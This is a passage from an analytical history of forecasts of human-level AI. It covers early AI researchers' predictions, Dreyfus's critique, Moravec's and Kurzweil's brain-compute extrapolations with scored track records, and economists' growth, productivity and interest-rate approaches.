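| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1994, give or take ten years |

The targets differ a little, but Good's date clearly moved later, by 16 years between 1962 and 1970. He deserves credit for stating ranges, which few others did, but they were far too narrow for something that nobody knew how to build. The date he gave in 1970 fell outside the range he had given in 1959.

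### The quotation in *Life* magazine

Perhaps the most famous forecast of the period is attributed to Minsky, who said he never made it. In November 1970 *Life* published "Meet Shaky, the first electronic person", Brad Darrach's article about a Stanford robot. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine as generally intelligent as an average human being, and that it would educate itself to genius level within months. Darrach reported that other researchers thought this a little wishful and wanted to allow 15 years.

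Minsky denied the quotation as soon as he saw it and wrote a long rebuttal. In a later interview he said that Darrach had made it up. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach at the laboratory, recalled that the article described the robot hurrying between offices, but that his team had been changing computers and never demonstrated anything. Muehlhauser points out errors in the article that anyone can check. Darrach misspelled the robot's name, Shakey, and called Turing "Ronald". He also wrote that the robot could explore the Moon for months without guidance from Earth, although it could barely get down a straight corridor.

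The case for Minsky is not conclusive. Muehlhauser did not find a copy of the rebuttal, and the earliest evidence he found of Minsky endorsing a very wide range of dates is from 1981. But Darrach's article is so unreliable that it is poor evidence for an exact number of years, and the quotation should not count as Minsky's forecast. Armstrong and colleagues nonetheless cite the article as their example of the claim that AI is "just around the corner".

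### Pierce and Shannon

The optimists did not persuade everyone. At a panel discussion in 1961, John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, described the limits of existing programs. John McCarthy, who had helped organize the Dartmouth meeting, told him that his picture was "static" and almost completely false. Minsky said that the IBM 704, a computer from 1954, might need only more memory to match human intelligence in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. A 2015 smartphone does arithmetic about 2.9 million times faster than a 704. Minsky also offered to bet that a 704 could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce replied that these were "nice bets" but asked how long they would have to wait.

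Shannon, who spoke at the same event, had thought harder about the obstacles. He agreed that a computer could in principle imitate a brain, but only if somebody first described the brain exactly, which nobody could do. He suspected that recognizing patterns and translating languages would require a new type of computer, whose individual components had no easily described jobs. Such a computer might be very hard to design. In 1963 he added that good translation programs would need at least a primitive notion of meaning. He expected remarkable advances from heuristic programs within ten or twenty years, but nothing spectacular in that time from simulating nerve cells. He thought machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

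Most of this was right. The computer Shannon imagined resembles a neural network, although today's networks run on digital machines. He never named a year, so nobody can calculate his error as they can Simon's or Good's.

### Why small successes did not lead to large ones

Most of the early programs worked by searching through possible steps. Suppose a theorem prover can check a million sequences of steps per second. If it has ten choices at each step, it may have to check up to 10ⁿ sequences to find a proof of n steps. A good heuristic might rule out seven of the ten choices at each step, which leaves up to 3ⁿ sequences.

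| Length of proof | Ten choices per step | Three choices per step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 0.1 seconds | Under a thousandth of a second |
| 20 steps | About 3 million years | 58 minutes |
| 40 steps | About 3 × 10²⁶ years | About 385,000 years |

This growth is called the combinatorial explosion. Faster hardware hardly helps, because a computer a thousand times faster can find proofs only three steps longer when there are ten choices at each step, and about six steps longer when there are three. The heuristic helps far more, but the search still grows exponentially with the length of the proof. The founders had mostly tested their programs on small problems, and success on those is weak evidence of how a program will do on large ones, because at five steps a program with no heuristic looks as capable as one with a good heuristic.

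Researchers learned the limits of the first programs by trying to build something bigger. Danny Hillis, later a computer designer, arrived at MIT's AI laboratory in 1974 and found the field growing explosively. A few years later, he recalled, "The simple demonstrations turned out to be just that." Newell increasingly worked on the inflexibilities that kept the first programs from growing into a general theory of the mind, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1997). Decades later, Minsky told an interviewer that the field had only "collections of dumb specialists in small domains", a remark quoted in American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*.

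Chess made the mistake harder to notice. Many early researchers believed that whoever understood great chess would understand the core of human thought. This was a reasonable guess, since good chess players seem clever, but a chess program starts with complete rules, a small board and an exact definition of winning. Researchers could have noticed the difference from Simon and Newell's own lecture, which listed vague goals and essential facts expressed in words among the features that made executives' problems hard. Chess has neither. Deep Blue eventually won by examining around 200 million positions a second, but it could not do executive work such as drafting a sick-leave policy.

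### Dreyfus's critique

Hubert Dreyfus had seen much of this by 1965, when RAND published his *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. He surveyed work on games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and found that each had succeeded quickly on simple cases and then stagnated. He pointed out that alchemists had been so encouraged by extracting mercury from what looked like dirt that they kept trying to make gold for centuries.

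Dreyfus's explanation was that people do not think by searching through lists. A chess player notices that one part of the board looks important, and only then starts counting out moves. A listener uses the situation to settle what an ambiguous sentence means, usually without noticing the ambiguity. People can recognize a face without checking it against a list of features. Dreyfus doubted that programmers could reduce these abilities to explicit rules, because the hard part was deciding which facts mattered, and programmers had usually done that themselves before the program started.

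Dreyfus's background was in phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience, and Muehlhauser had expected to side with his critics. After reading Dreyfus's report, Muehlhauser concluded that its criticism of 1960s AI was largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Later events support him, since the systems that now translate well and recognize faces learned to do so from examples, without anyone writing out the rules.

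Dreyfus overstated his conclusion. He often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer", when other passages make clear that he meant a computer running the rule-based programs of his day. Taken literally, the claim is false, since neural networks on digital computers now do many of the things he listed. He also gave no reason to think that a better method was far away. His tone put off AI researchers, who mostly ignored him or answered claims he had not made. Armstrong and colleagues think he could have improved the field if he had been less antagonistic. They also point out that any sensible person in the 1950s and 1960s would have made the mistake of trusting the Dartmouth scientists over an outside philosopher.

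### The retreat after 1973

By the mid-1970s most AI researchers knew that human-level AI would be much harder than they had hoped. In Britain the mathematician James Lighthill assessed the field for the government, which published his report in 1973. He wanted money to go to industrial and biomedical applications instead of robots. The government used the report to end support for AI research at all but two universities. In the United States, DARPA reduced its funding at about the same time. Histories disagree about how bad the decade was, and one treats 1975 to 1985 as a boom.

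Donald Michie, whose Edinburgh laboratory was one of Lighthill's main targets, had meanwhile organized a meeting on the social implications of machine intelligence. Ten men met at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como in June 1972. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) reconstructs the meeting from archives. On the first day and again on the last, Michie handed out a questionnaire asking when machines would approximate adult human intelligence, on a scale from five to fifty years. He later polled 67 computer scientists with the same survey. At the meeting, the group discussed dangers including losing control of systems too complex to understand. They jointly concluded that machine intelligence needed more time to develop, and proposed no action.

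McCarthy had written to Michie in April that the participants might waste each other's time. He thought people could probably make programs more intelligent than humans in every way, but that some fundamental discoveries were missing. In his view, researchers had probably not even identified the basic problems, and solving them might take another Newton or Einstein. He thought it could take as little as five years or as long as five hundred.

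Muehlhauser found no source for McCarthy's famous range earlier than 1977, but the letter shows that McCarthy was using it at least five years before that. McCarthy had also changed his mind, if the roboticist Hans Moravec was right that he founded his Stanford project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. The new estimate reflected the uncertainty much better, but it was almost impossible to refute, since it would be wrong only if human-level AI arrived before 1977 or had still not arrived by 2472.

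Powell thinks the group was disingenuous when it said it was too early to speculate, because its members speculated freely and had funding to protect. His explanation fits Michie, who knew that Lighthill's report was coming. It fits McCarthy less well, because McCarthy gave technical reasons for not naming a date. But Powell is right that McCarthy's caution was selective. In the same letter, McCarthy was sure that AI would help people understand the consequences of their policies "much better than we understand them now".

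In the years that followed, few people estimated when human-level AI would arrive. The forecasts Muehlhauser examined include only three by individuals between 1971 and 1992, and all three extrapolated computer power instead of reasoning from what programs could do. When enthusiasm returned in the early 1980s, it was mainly about expert systems. One of them, R1, configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Good had thought that no artificial brain would be really useful until it was nearly able to design its successor, but R1 was useful without being close to that ability.

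The new boom alarmed researchers who remembered the 1960s. Patrick Winston of MIT said in 1982 that when money was short the field had become "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration", and he feared another round of disappointment. Drew McDermott, moderating a panel of senior researchers in 1984, said that colleagues who had been in AI for more than about four years were deeply uneasy that expectations might be too high. He urged researchers to prevent an "AI Winter" by disciplining themselves and educating the public.

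## Futurists: extending computer power to the brain's

Muehlhauser found three forecasts from the years between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. Moravec thought the founders of AI had failed mainly because their computers were far too slow. If he was right, forecasting becomes much easier, because forecasters can track the speed and price of computers but can't measure how many new ideas a thinking machine needs. A forecaster who also estimates the brain's computing power can calculate the year when an affordable computer will match it. Futurists have forecast human-level AI this way ever since, and the best known of them is the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

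### A million times too slow

In the early 1970s Moravec was a student at Stanford, trying to get a computer to see in depth. The laboratory's machine, a PDP-10, could not do even the simplest part of the job in real time. Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, worked out how far short it fell. The eye delivers about ten images a second, each with about a million points. He assumed that the brain applies about a thousand simple operations, such as finding edges, to each image, because the visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of nerve cells that performs one of them. A PDP-10 took 160 seconds to apply one such operation to one image:

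1,000 operations × 10 images per second × 160 seconds = 1.6 million

The computer was therefore about 1.6 million times too slow. He also calculated the gap more crudely, from the number of nerve cells and how often they can fire, and got a factor of roughly a million.

In 1976, $1,000 bought parts for a machine somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10. Moravec expected the microprocessor to make computing a hundred times cheaper within five years, and another ten times cheaper in the next five. By 1986, he calculated, a million dollars would buy the power of a million such machines, which was his estimate of the brain's power. Moravec (1978) predicted in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* that if software kept pace, machines that could think as well as people would begin to appear in ten years. Fifteen years after that, he expected them to cost about as much as a pocket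 calculator.

Moravec's forecast proved wrong about the price of computing before anyone could test its assumption about software. It implied that one MIPS (a million instructions per second, roughly the speed of a PDP-10) would cost about a dollar by 1986. According to his later figures, a workstation that fast cost about $10,000 in the mid-1980s, and an equally fast cheap personal computer still cost $1,000 in 1990.

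### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gave the version of the calculation that other futurists borrowed. He started with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and robot-vision programs did a similar job. It detects edges and movement at a million points, ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection:

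1,000,000 points × 10 images per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so he multiplied:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second

The second step is the risky one because it assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing for its size as the retina. Moravec's total also allows each nerve cell only 1,000 instructions a second, which he admitted was probably too few to simulate a real cell. He assumed that very efficient programs would instead imitate what groups of cells do together.

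Moravec checked the result against chess. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer would have needed about 16,000 instructions for each one. That makes Deep Blue equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, or a thirtieth of a brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Garry Kasparov could apply his brain to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency. This is weak support, because Moravec had no separate measure of Kasparov's efficiency, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

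Inexpensive computers in the late 1990s ran at about 500 MIPS. They had to become 200,000 times faster, which takes between 17 and 18 doublings. Moravec had found three different doubling times in the historical record, and the date depends on which one continues:

| Doubling time | When computers improved at this pace | Year a cheap computer reaches 100 million MIPS |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | From the war to 1980 | 2033 |
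| 18 months | 1980s | 2024 |
| 12 months | Late 1990s | 2016 |

Moravec forecast that home computers would have this much power before 2030, a date that left some room for progress to slow. He was about right. In the first half of the 2020s, graphics cards costing around $2,000 passed 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations a second, although they reach that speed only on work that splits into many parallel pieces.

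Moravec expected human-level machines to arrive later than hardware with the brain's computing power. He thought computers would take another half century to match people's strongest abilities. In *Rise of the Robots*, he predicted that robots would start to rival human intelligence by 2050.

### Why Moravec's date moved

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, described how his estimates had changed over thirty years.

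| When he made the estimate | Power of the brain, in operations per second | Machine he had in mind | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A project on the scale of Apollo, costing a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| 1976 | About a million PDP-10s | A $1 million computer | About 1986 |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer, with the effort that weapons laboratories spent | About 2000 |
| 1988, in his book *Mind Children* | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
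| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 home computer | Before 2030 |

Moravec's predicted date moved later mostly because he lowered his expectations of what anybody would pay for the computer. In 1974 he noticed that transistors became a hundred times cheaper every decade. At that rate, computing that costs a few billion dollars will cost $1,000 after about 32 years. His estimate of the brain's computing power also rose a hundredfold, which adds ten more years. Together these changes move 1984 to 2026, which accounts for nearly all of the difference between his first date and his last. His original price trend held up well, but in 1976 he used a much steeper one instead.

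Moravec also used his theory to explain why AI had disappointed people for so long. Computers became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI laboratories kept buying cheaper machines, so a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS in 1990. After that, the power available to each program doubled every year, and robots began to drive long distances. Many AI researchers scoffed at the idea that intelligent machines would arrive within decades and suggested centuries instead. Moravec replied that they were extrapolating from thirty years in which their field had hardly used faster machines.

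### Kurzweil's accelerating returns

Kurzweil, in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, counted connections between nerve cells instead of scaling up the retina:

100 billion cells × 1,000 connections × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

This is 200 times Moravec's figure, but if computers double in power every year, they become 200 times as powerful in under eight years. With steady exponential growth, even a large disagreement about the brain's computing power therefore changes the predicted date fairly little.

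Kurzweil therefore needed the growth to continue, and he argued that it would speed up. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he calls this the law of accelerating returns. Engineers use each generation of technology to build the next, so the doubling time shrinks. When one technology reaches its limits, as vacuum tubes did in the 1950s, the pressure to replace it produces another. He traced the growth of computing from the American census of 1890 through two world wars and the Depression, and applied the same law to biological evolution.

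Armstrong and colleagues tested the law by asking whether it would still hold if history had gone slightly differently. A few more meteor impacts could have delayed the evolution of life by millions of years, and the ancient Greeks might have started a small industrial revolution, so a law that fixes the pace of evolution and industrialization is almost certainly wrong. The part about computing is much more plausible, because it is hard to imagine a modern industrial world in which computers did not improve exponentially.

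Dan Luu, a programmer who reviewed the records of well-known futurists, judges Kurzweil more harshly, even on computing. He thinks Kurzweil fitted a curve to selected points and ignored what chip engineers already knew, that smaller transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed. The engineers were right about single processors, which stopped getting much faster in the mid-2000s. Graphics chips kept improving by doing more calculations at once, which helped Kurzweil's trend but did not make it accelerate. In the early 2000s, Kurzweil told Edge, in *THE SINGULARITY*, that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second in about twenty years, but nothing at that price came close in the early 2020s.

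He has not changed his two famous dates, and repeated both in his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do", and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines, an event he calls the Singularity. The 2029 forecast has three years left, but its target is at least as demanding as HLMI.

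### A small network

Other futurists reached similar dates. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who had popularized the word "singularity", wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this estimate largely on the steady improvement of hardware.

Ray Solomonoff, who had attended the Dartmouth meeting, published a paper in 1985 on the time scale of AI. He was mainly interested in what would happen once machines could do computer research themselves. If the first doubling of their power takes four years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into eight years (4 + 2 + 1 + ...), though real machines would reach some physical limit first.

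In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that superintelligence could well arrive in the first third of the 21st century. He took Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations a second as a lower bound for the brain's computing power and 10¹⁷ as an upper bound. He expected the fastest computers to reach the lower bound between 2004 and 2008 and the upper bound between 2015 and 2024. Supercomputers did so in about 2005 and 2018, so both hardware forecasts were correct.

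These people did not reach their conclusions independently. Muehlhauser attributes 18 of 65 published individual forecasts of human-level AI to a close group of futurists that formed in the 1990s. They discussed the singularity and the technological enhancement of human beings on the mailing lists Extropy Chat and SL4. Those who did not use the lists corresponded with people who did. Moravec, Vinge and Bostrom had university careers, but the discussion took place mostly outside universities. In February 2001, when Kurzweil put a summary of his next book online, J. R. Molloy (2001) pasted the whole text into a message to fellow futurists in case it disappeared from the Internet.

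The eighteen forecasts came from people who read each other's work, so they are much weaker evidence than eighteen separate calculations, and several may rest on the same retina-based estimate of the brain's computing power. The collection is also biased. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky was one of the forecasters, worked with the contractors who assembled the collection, and Muehlhauser suspects that searchers from another circle would have found quite different forecasts.

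### Scoring Kurzweil

Kurzweil made well over a hundred predictions for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), so he has a longer record than any other futurist here. How many of the predictions count as correct depends heavily on who is judging.

| Who scored | What they scored | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil himself | 147 predictions for 2009 | 86% |
| Nine volunteers recruited by Stuart Armstrong | 172 statements from the same chapter of predictions | 42% true or weakly true |
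| Volunteers from the site Youtopia | The same book's predictions for 2009 | 30% true or weakly true |
| Luu, working alone | Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions | 7% |

Armstrong's method was the most careful. He gave each of nine volunteers the 172 statements in random order, and they graded as many as they liked on a five-point scale from true to false. They allowed two years' grace, so a prediction counted as true if it had come true by 2011. One volunteer, Olivia Schaefer, graded all 172. Of the 531 verdicts, 46% were false or weakly false and 11% were "cannot decide". The Youtopia exercise had no such randomization. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong concludes that Kurzweil is an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself.

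Much of the gap comes from how the scorers read the wording. Kurzweil had predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he marked himself correct because people clipped iPods to their sleeves. He counted other predictions as "essentially correct" because he thought they were only a few years from coming true, and he said he had made his predictions for decades, not exact years. The volunteers' method could also be too generous. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be conventional. A scorer who split that sentence into two predictions could mark the trivial one, about local roads, as true.

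The volunteers were hardly hostile to Kurzweil, since Armstrong recruited them through LessWrong, a website that MIRI had created and where many readers took the singularity seriously. When Armstrong repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's 2019 predictions, 34 volunteers graded 105 statements. About half their verdicts were outright "false", and only about a quarter were true or weakly true. Kurzweil did especially badly on virtual reality. One commenter on the earlier audit noticed that he had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but done much better on software, such as speech recognition.

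Most of these predictions concern gadgets, medicine and social habits, so the scores provide little direct evidence about Kurzweil's 2029 date for human-level AI. But they show that he tends to expect things too early, and that his own account of his record is no reason to trust that date.

### Whether hardware brings the software

John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, made the main objection within weeks of the 1976 essay. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he doubted that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times more computer power, a thousand times what Moravec asked for. He also thought existing computers could reach that level if somebody programmed them well enough.

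McCarthy tested the claim by reasoning that a computer that is merely too slow should still get the right answer eventually. By Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 could do everything the visual brain does to one picture in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if he knew a brute-force solution to vision, he should have been able to demonstrate it. He could not, because nobody knew which thousand operations to apply.

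Moravec answered that researchers find out by trying things. At 44 hours a picture, they can make about 200 attempts a year. With a fast machine, they can compare many previously impractical methods, and the results suggest better ones. He compared this to flight, where engineers learned most of their aerodynamics after they had engines strong enough to get a clumsy airplane off the ground. "With enough power anything will fly," he wrote. McCarthy partly conceded the point, saying that the shortest path to AI might well include the million-fold increase.

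Foresight Institute's *early retirement how soon* also raises the possibility that the missing idea comes late, when enough computing power to run a human-level mind is already cheap. Hardware trends would then give almost no warning, and the change would be sudden.

Events since 2012 mostly favor Moravec. That year Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network trained on two graphics cards made for video games. The basic method dated from the 1980s. Training took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, which would have taken a 1-MIPS computer about 15,000 years, so researchers with PDP-10s could not have discovered how well the method worked. Samuel Albanie, whom *The compute theory of everything* (2026) quotes, spent months at Oxford designing specialized vision systems. In early 2021 he was shocked when a simple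 system trained with far more computation beat them.

Moravec was also largely right about the order in which machines would gain human abilities. He ranked chess and theorem proving among the easier ones for machines, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction among the hardest. AI proved famous conjectures in 2026, when household robots were still rare. However, chatbots learned to hold a conversation earlier than his ranking suggests.

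McCarthy was right that computing power alone would not be enough. Supercomputers passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's power in about 2005, but nothing like human-level AI followed for well over a decade. Researchers still had to invent better network designs and learn how to train them. The blogger who quotes Albanie thinks that power alone is still not enough, and that language models will need a different architecture that combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning. The mathematical proofs of 2026 do not settle the question, because language models wrote them and a symbolic program checked them. But in fifty years no evidence has supported McCarthy's stronger claim, that the computers of 1976 were already fast enough.

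Even with the right theory, a forecaster has to choose an estimate of the brain's computing power and a budget for the computer that will match it. Moravec's estimate and the world's largest computer give 2005. Bostrom's upper bound and the same computer give 2018, and Kurzweil's estimate and a $1,000 machine give some year after 2026. Nothing about the brain determines which budget matters. All three dates are also based on the computing power needed to run a mind, but training one turned out to take more. Research institutes later tried to estimate the training requirement directly.

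## Economists: growth records, base rates and market prices

Economists prefer to measure AI's effects on the economy rather than the price of computing, the input that futurists measured. If machines can do people's work, they should eventually change how much a country produces, how its income is divided between workers and owners, and what it costs to borrow. Until those figures change, or there is a historical reason to think they soon will, most economists expect the next decade to look much like the last.

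### The automation commission of 1966

In the early 1960s many Americans believed that automation was destroying jobs for good. Unemployment rose from 5.0% in June 1959 to 7.1% in May 1961, and Conversable Economist (2014) quotes a 1961 *TIME* article, "The Automation Jobless". In 1964 Congress created a commission to study how technology would affect employment over the next ten years. Its members included union leaders and Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM, who dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers because his company sold them. Only two of the fourteen members were economists, as The New York Review of Books pointed out, but the commission reasoned as economists do. One of the two was Robert Solow, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on growth.

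In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress rejected the idea that the country would soon produce so much with so few workers that paid employment would become obsolete. It knew of no direct way to measure technological progress, so it used output per hour of work. In the private economy, output per hour had grown by 2% a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War, and by 3.2% a year from 1947 to 1965. Much of the acceleration came from farming. Outside agriculture, growth had risen only from 2% to 2.5%. The commission concluded that technology was changing faster than before, but that a "sharp break" had not happened and was unlikely in the next decade.

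The commission also argued from the delay between an innovation's discovery and its economic effect. A study of 20 major innovations found that the average time from discovery to commercial product had fallen from 37 years in the early 20th century to 14 after 1945. The commission allowed perhaps another five years before an innovation had a large effect on the economy. Anything that would matter much by 1976 should therefore have been visibly on its way to market already in 1966, and nobody was then close to selling a machine that could do most human work.

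The commission was right at a time when several AI researchers were badly wrong. RAND's automation panel had expected office automation to displace a quarter of the work force in the 1970s. The commission published a government projection that clerical jobs would grow from 10.7 million in 1964 to 14.6 million in 1975, and the actual number was about 15 million. Its other figures were less accurate. It expected output per hour to keep rising by about 2.8% a year, but growth slowed in the 1970s. The job projections assumed 3% unemployment in 1975, but a recession raised the rate to 8.5%.

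Congress had asked the commission only about the next ten years, and it did not forecast beyond that. Its rule about delays also gives less warning as the delays shrink. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI was selling access to a model built on it by 2020. Productivity figures can also lag behind the spread of a technology. Solow himself complained in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

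### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, an economist who had worked in AI for Lockheed and NASA, looked at a much longer record and found that sharp breaks in growth do happen. His *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) used estimates of world output going back two million years. For most of that time people lived near subsistence, so historians can roughly estimate output from population. He found that three periods of steady exponential growth fit the data well, and he added the earlier growth of animal brains for comparison.

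| What was growing | Time to double | Speed-up over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | |
| Hunting economy | 224,000 years | About 150 times |
| Farming economy | 909 years | About 250 times |
| Industrial economy | 6.3 years | About 140 times |

(The world economy was actually doubling about every 15 years. In Hanson's model it is still partway through a slow change from farming to industry, and 6.3 years is the pace at the end of that change.)

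If another jump were about as large as the earlier ones, the doubling time would fall from 6.3 years (329 weeks) to between 329 / 250 ≈ 1.3 weeks and 329 / 140 ≈ 2.3 weeks. Hanson later argued in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* that such a speed-up needs an extraordinary new tool, and that human-level machine intelligence "would do nicely".

To date the jump, Hanson asked how much each growth mode had enlarged the economy before the next one took over. Hunting had produced 8.9 doublings and farming 7.6. Industry had already produced more than nine, so the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. When he instead counted how many times each mode had doubled while it was dominant, he got 2067 or 2075. He concluded only that a jump was likely within a century.

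Hanson tested his models by fitting them to data that stopped in 1900. World output grew 37-fold over the next hundred years. His preferred model predicted a 22-fold increase, because it put the shift to industry 40 years later than when fitted to the full data. A simpler model, which adds four exponential curves together, predicted 35-fold, but it gives a next doubling time of anywhere from 18 days to four years. Only the preferred model, which did worse in the test, gives consistent estimates of one to two weeks.

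Econlib (2008) quotes Hanson as saying that growth could speed up 60 to 250 times, cutting the world economy's doubling time from 15 years to "a week to a month". But dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. His range is correct only if the starting doubling time is six years, as in the earlier paper.

Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* raises the main objection, that nobody has a strong reason to expect growth modes to follow a pattern. There have been only two jumps between human economies, and Hanson had to include the evolution of brains to get a third. Cold Takes still treats his extrapolation as a reasonable best guess if a pattern exists.

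Growth may instead have accelerated continuously, with the growth rate rising in proportion to the size of the economy. Each doubling would then be shorter than the last, as in Solomonoff's calculation, and output would become infinite on a definite date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to world population, and it became infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. The population that day was about 8.3 billion. Ben Garfinkel examined several datasets in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* and found little support for continuous acceleration, so Hanson's separate modes are the more plausible description of the past.

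### Hanson's question to AI researchers

In 2012 Hanson used a much shorter record, asking people who had spent twenty years in one subfield of AI what share of the distance to human ability it had covered in that time. His own guess in *AI Progress Estimate* was 5–10%, without noticeable acceleration, and the first few people he asked agreed. At 5% every twenty years, the whole distance would take 20 / 0.05 = 400 years. Twenty of those had passed, so human-level ability would be 380 years away, in 2392.

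Hanson went on asking until 2017, and AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists the answers, which varied a great deal:

| Subfield | Share of the distance covered in 20 years |
|---|---|
| Satisfying constraints, as in scheduling | Already past human level |
| Natural language processing | 20%, and later 10% from another researcher |
| Knowledge representation | 10% |
| Analogical reasoning | 5% |
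| Robotic grasping | Under 1% |
| Explanations that people can understand | Under 0.5% |

Hanson had asked about fifteen people he met at conferences and private events. AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, put a similar question to machine learning researchers in 2016 and got a median date of 2056, according to *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*. The answers implied 2044 for researchers with less than ten years in their subfield and 2162 for those with at least twenty, although only eight people were in the second group. Hanson's late date therefore comes partly from asking only veterans, whose twenty years included a long period before neural networks became widely used.

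More seriously, the calculation assumes that progress is linear. If you have $1 and it doubles every year, you will have about a million dollars after 20 years, but after ten you will have only $1,024, or 0.1% of the total. Hanson's method would then predict a wait of another 10,000 years. AI's inputs were also growing roughly exponentially, since the computing power available to researchers had increased about a thousandfold in two decades. So even if an expert was right that the field had covered 5% of the distance, the resulting date could be wrong by centuries.

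Language provides the clearest test of the extrapolation. Claire Cardie's 2013 answer of 20% implies human-level ability in 2093. By the mid-2020s, language models could translate, summarize and answer questions about as well as most people, so the extrapolation was about 70 years too late. Robotic grasping has improved much more slowly, as the experts' answers suggested.

Hanson's two methods seem to contradict each other, since one points to explosive economic growth this century and the other to human-level AI centuries later. He reconciled them by expecting people to learn first how to scan human brains and run copies of them on computers, which would speed up the economy without anyone having to understand intelligence.

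### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the Nobel-winning economist William Nordhaus examined whether ordinary economic statistics showed an explosion in growth approaching. He argued that the answer depends on how easily computers and software can substitute for conventional inputs such as labor, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, cheap computing can increasingly replace workers, but if it is below 1, the economy still needs people for some work, and the supply of labor limits growth.

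A made-up economy with a fixed number of workers L and an amount K of computing shows how much this matters. Its output is

Y = (K^a + L^a)^(1/a), where a = (σ − 1)/σ

Start with K = L = 1 and then multiply the computing by 1,000:

| | σ = 1.25 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Output grows by a factor of | 96 | 2 |
| Owners' share of income goes from 50% to | 80% | 0.1% |

With σ = 0.5, output can never more than double, however much computing the economy has. Nordhaus simulated an economy with σ = 1.25 and technology that made capital 10% more effective each year. Hanson noted in *Failed Singularity Model* that growth in this simulation accelerates even though innovation never speeds up, because capital slowly comes to dominate the economy.

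In an economy on this path, productivity should grow faster and faster, and capital's share of income should climb toward 100%. Nordhaus derived six such predictions and found that the data contradicted four, including the first, since productivity growth was slowing. He concluded that the singularity was "not near". The summary *Are we approaching the singularity?* gives his result as no earlier than 2100.

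These tests work well for a gradual takeover by computers but poorly for a sudden one, because machines that can't yet replace workers will have little effect on national accounts, however close they are to being able to. In an example in Hanson's paper, a new growth mode has raised the growth rate by less than 0.4% of its previous value by 2040. No statistician would notice that, and Nordhaus's tests would still find nothing. The increase reaches 6% in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

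### What interest rates imply

Bond prices should respond earlier, since investors care about the future. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, argued that if investors expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high. The EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect what is known. A standard equation relates the real rate r to economic growth:

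r = ρ + θg

Here ρ is impatience, the extra value people put on having something now rather than later, and g is the growth rate of consumption. θ measures how quickly the benefit of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If θ = 1, doubling a person's spending halves the benefit they get from one more dollar.

If ρ = 1% and θ = 1, ordinary growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 1% + 2% = 3%. Explosive growth of 30% gives 31%, because people who expect to be much richer soon would rather borrow than save, and lenders need a high return to give up spending now. If θ is 2, the two rates are 5% and 61%. The prospect of extinction also raises rates, because people have less reason to save for a future they may not live to see. A 5% annual risk of extinction would add about five percentage points.

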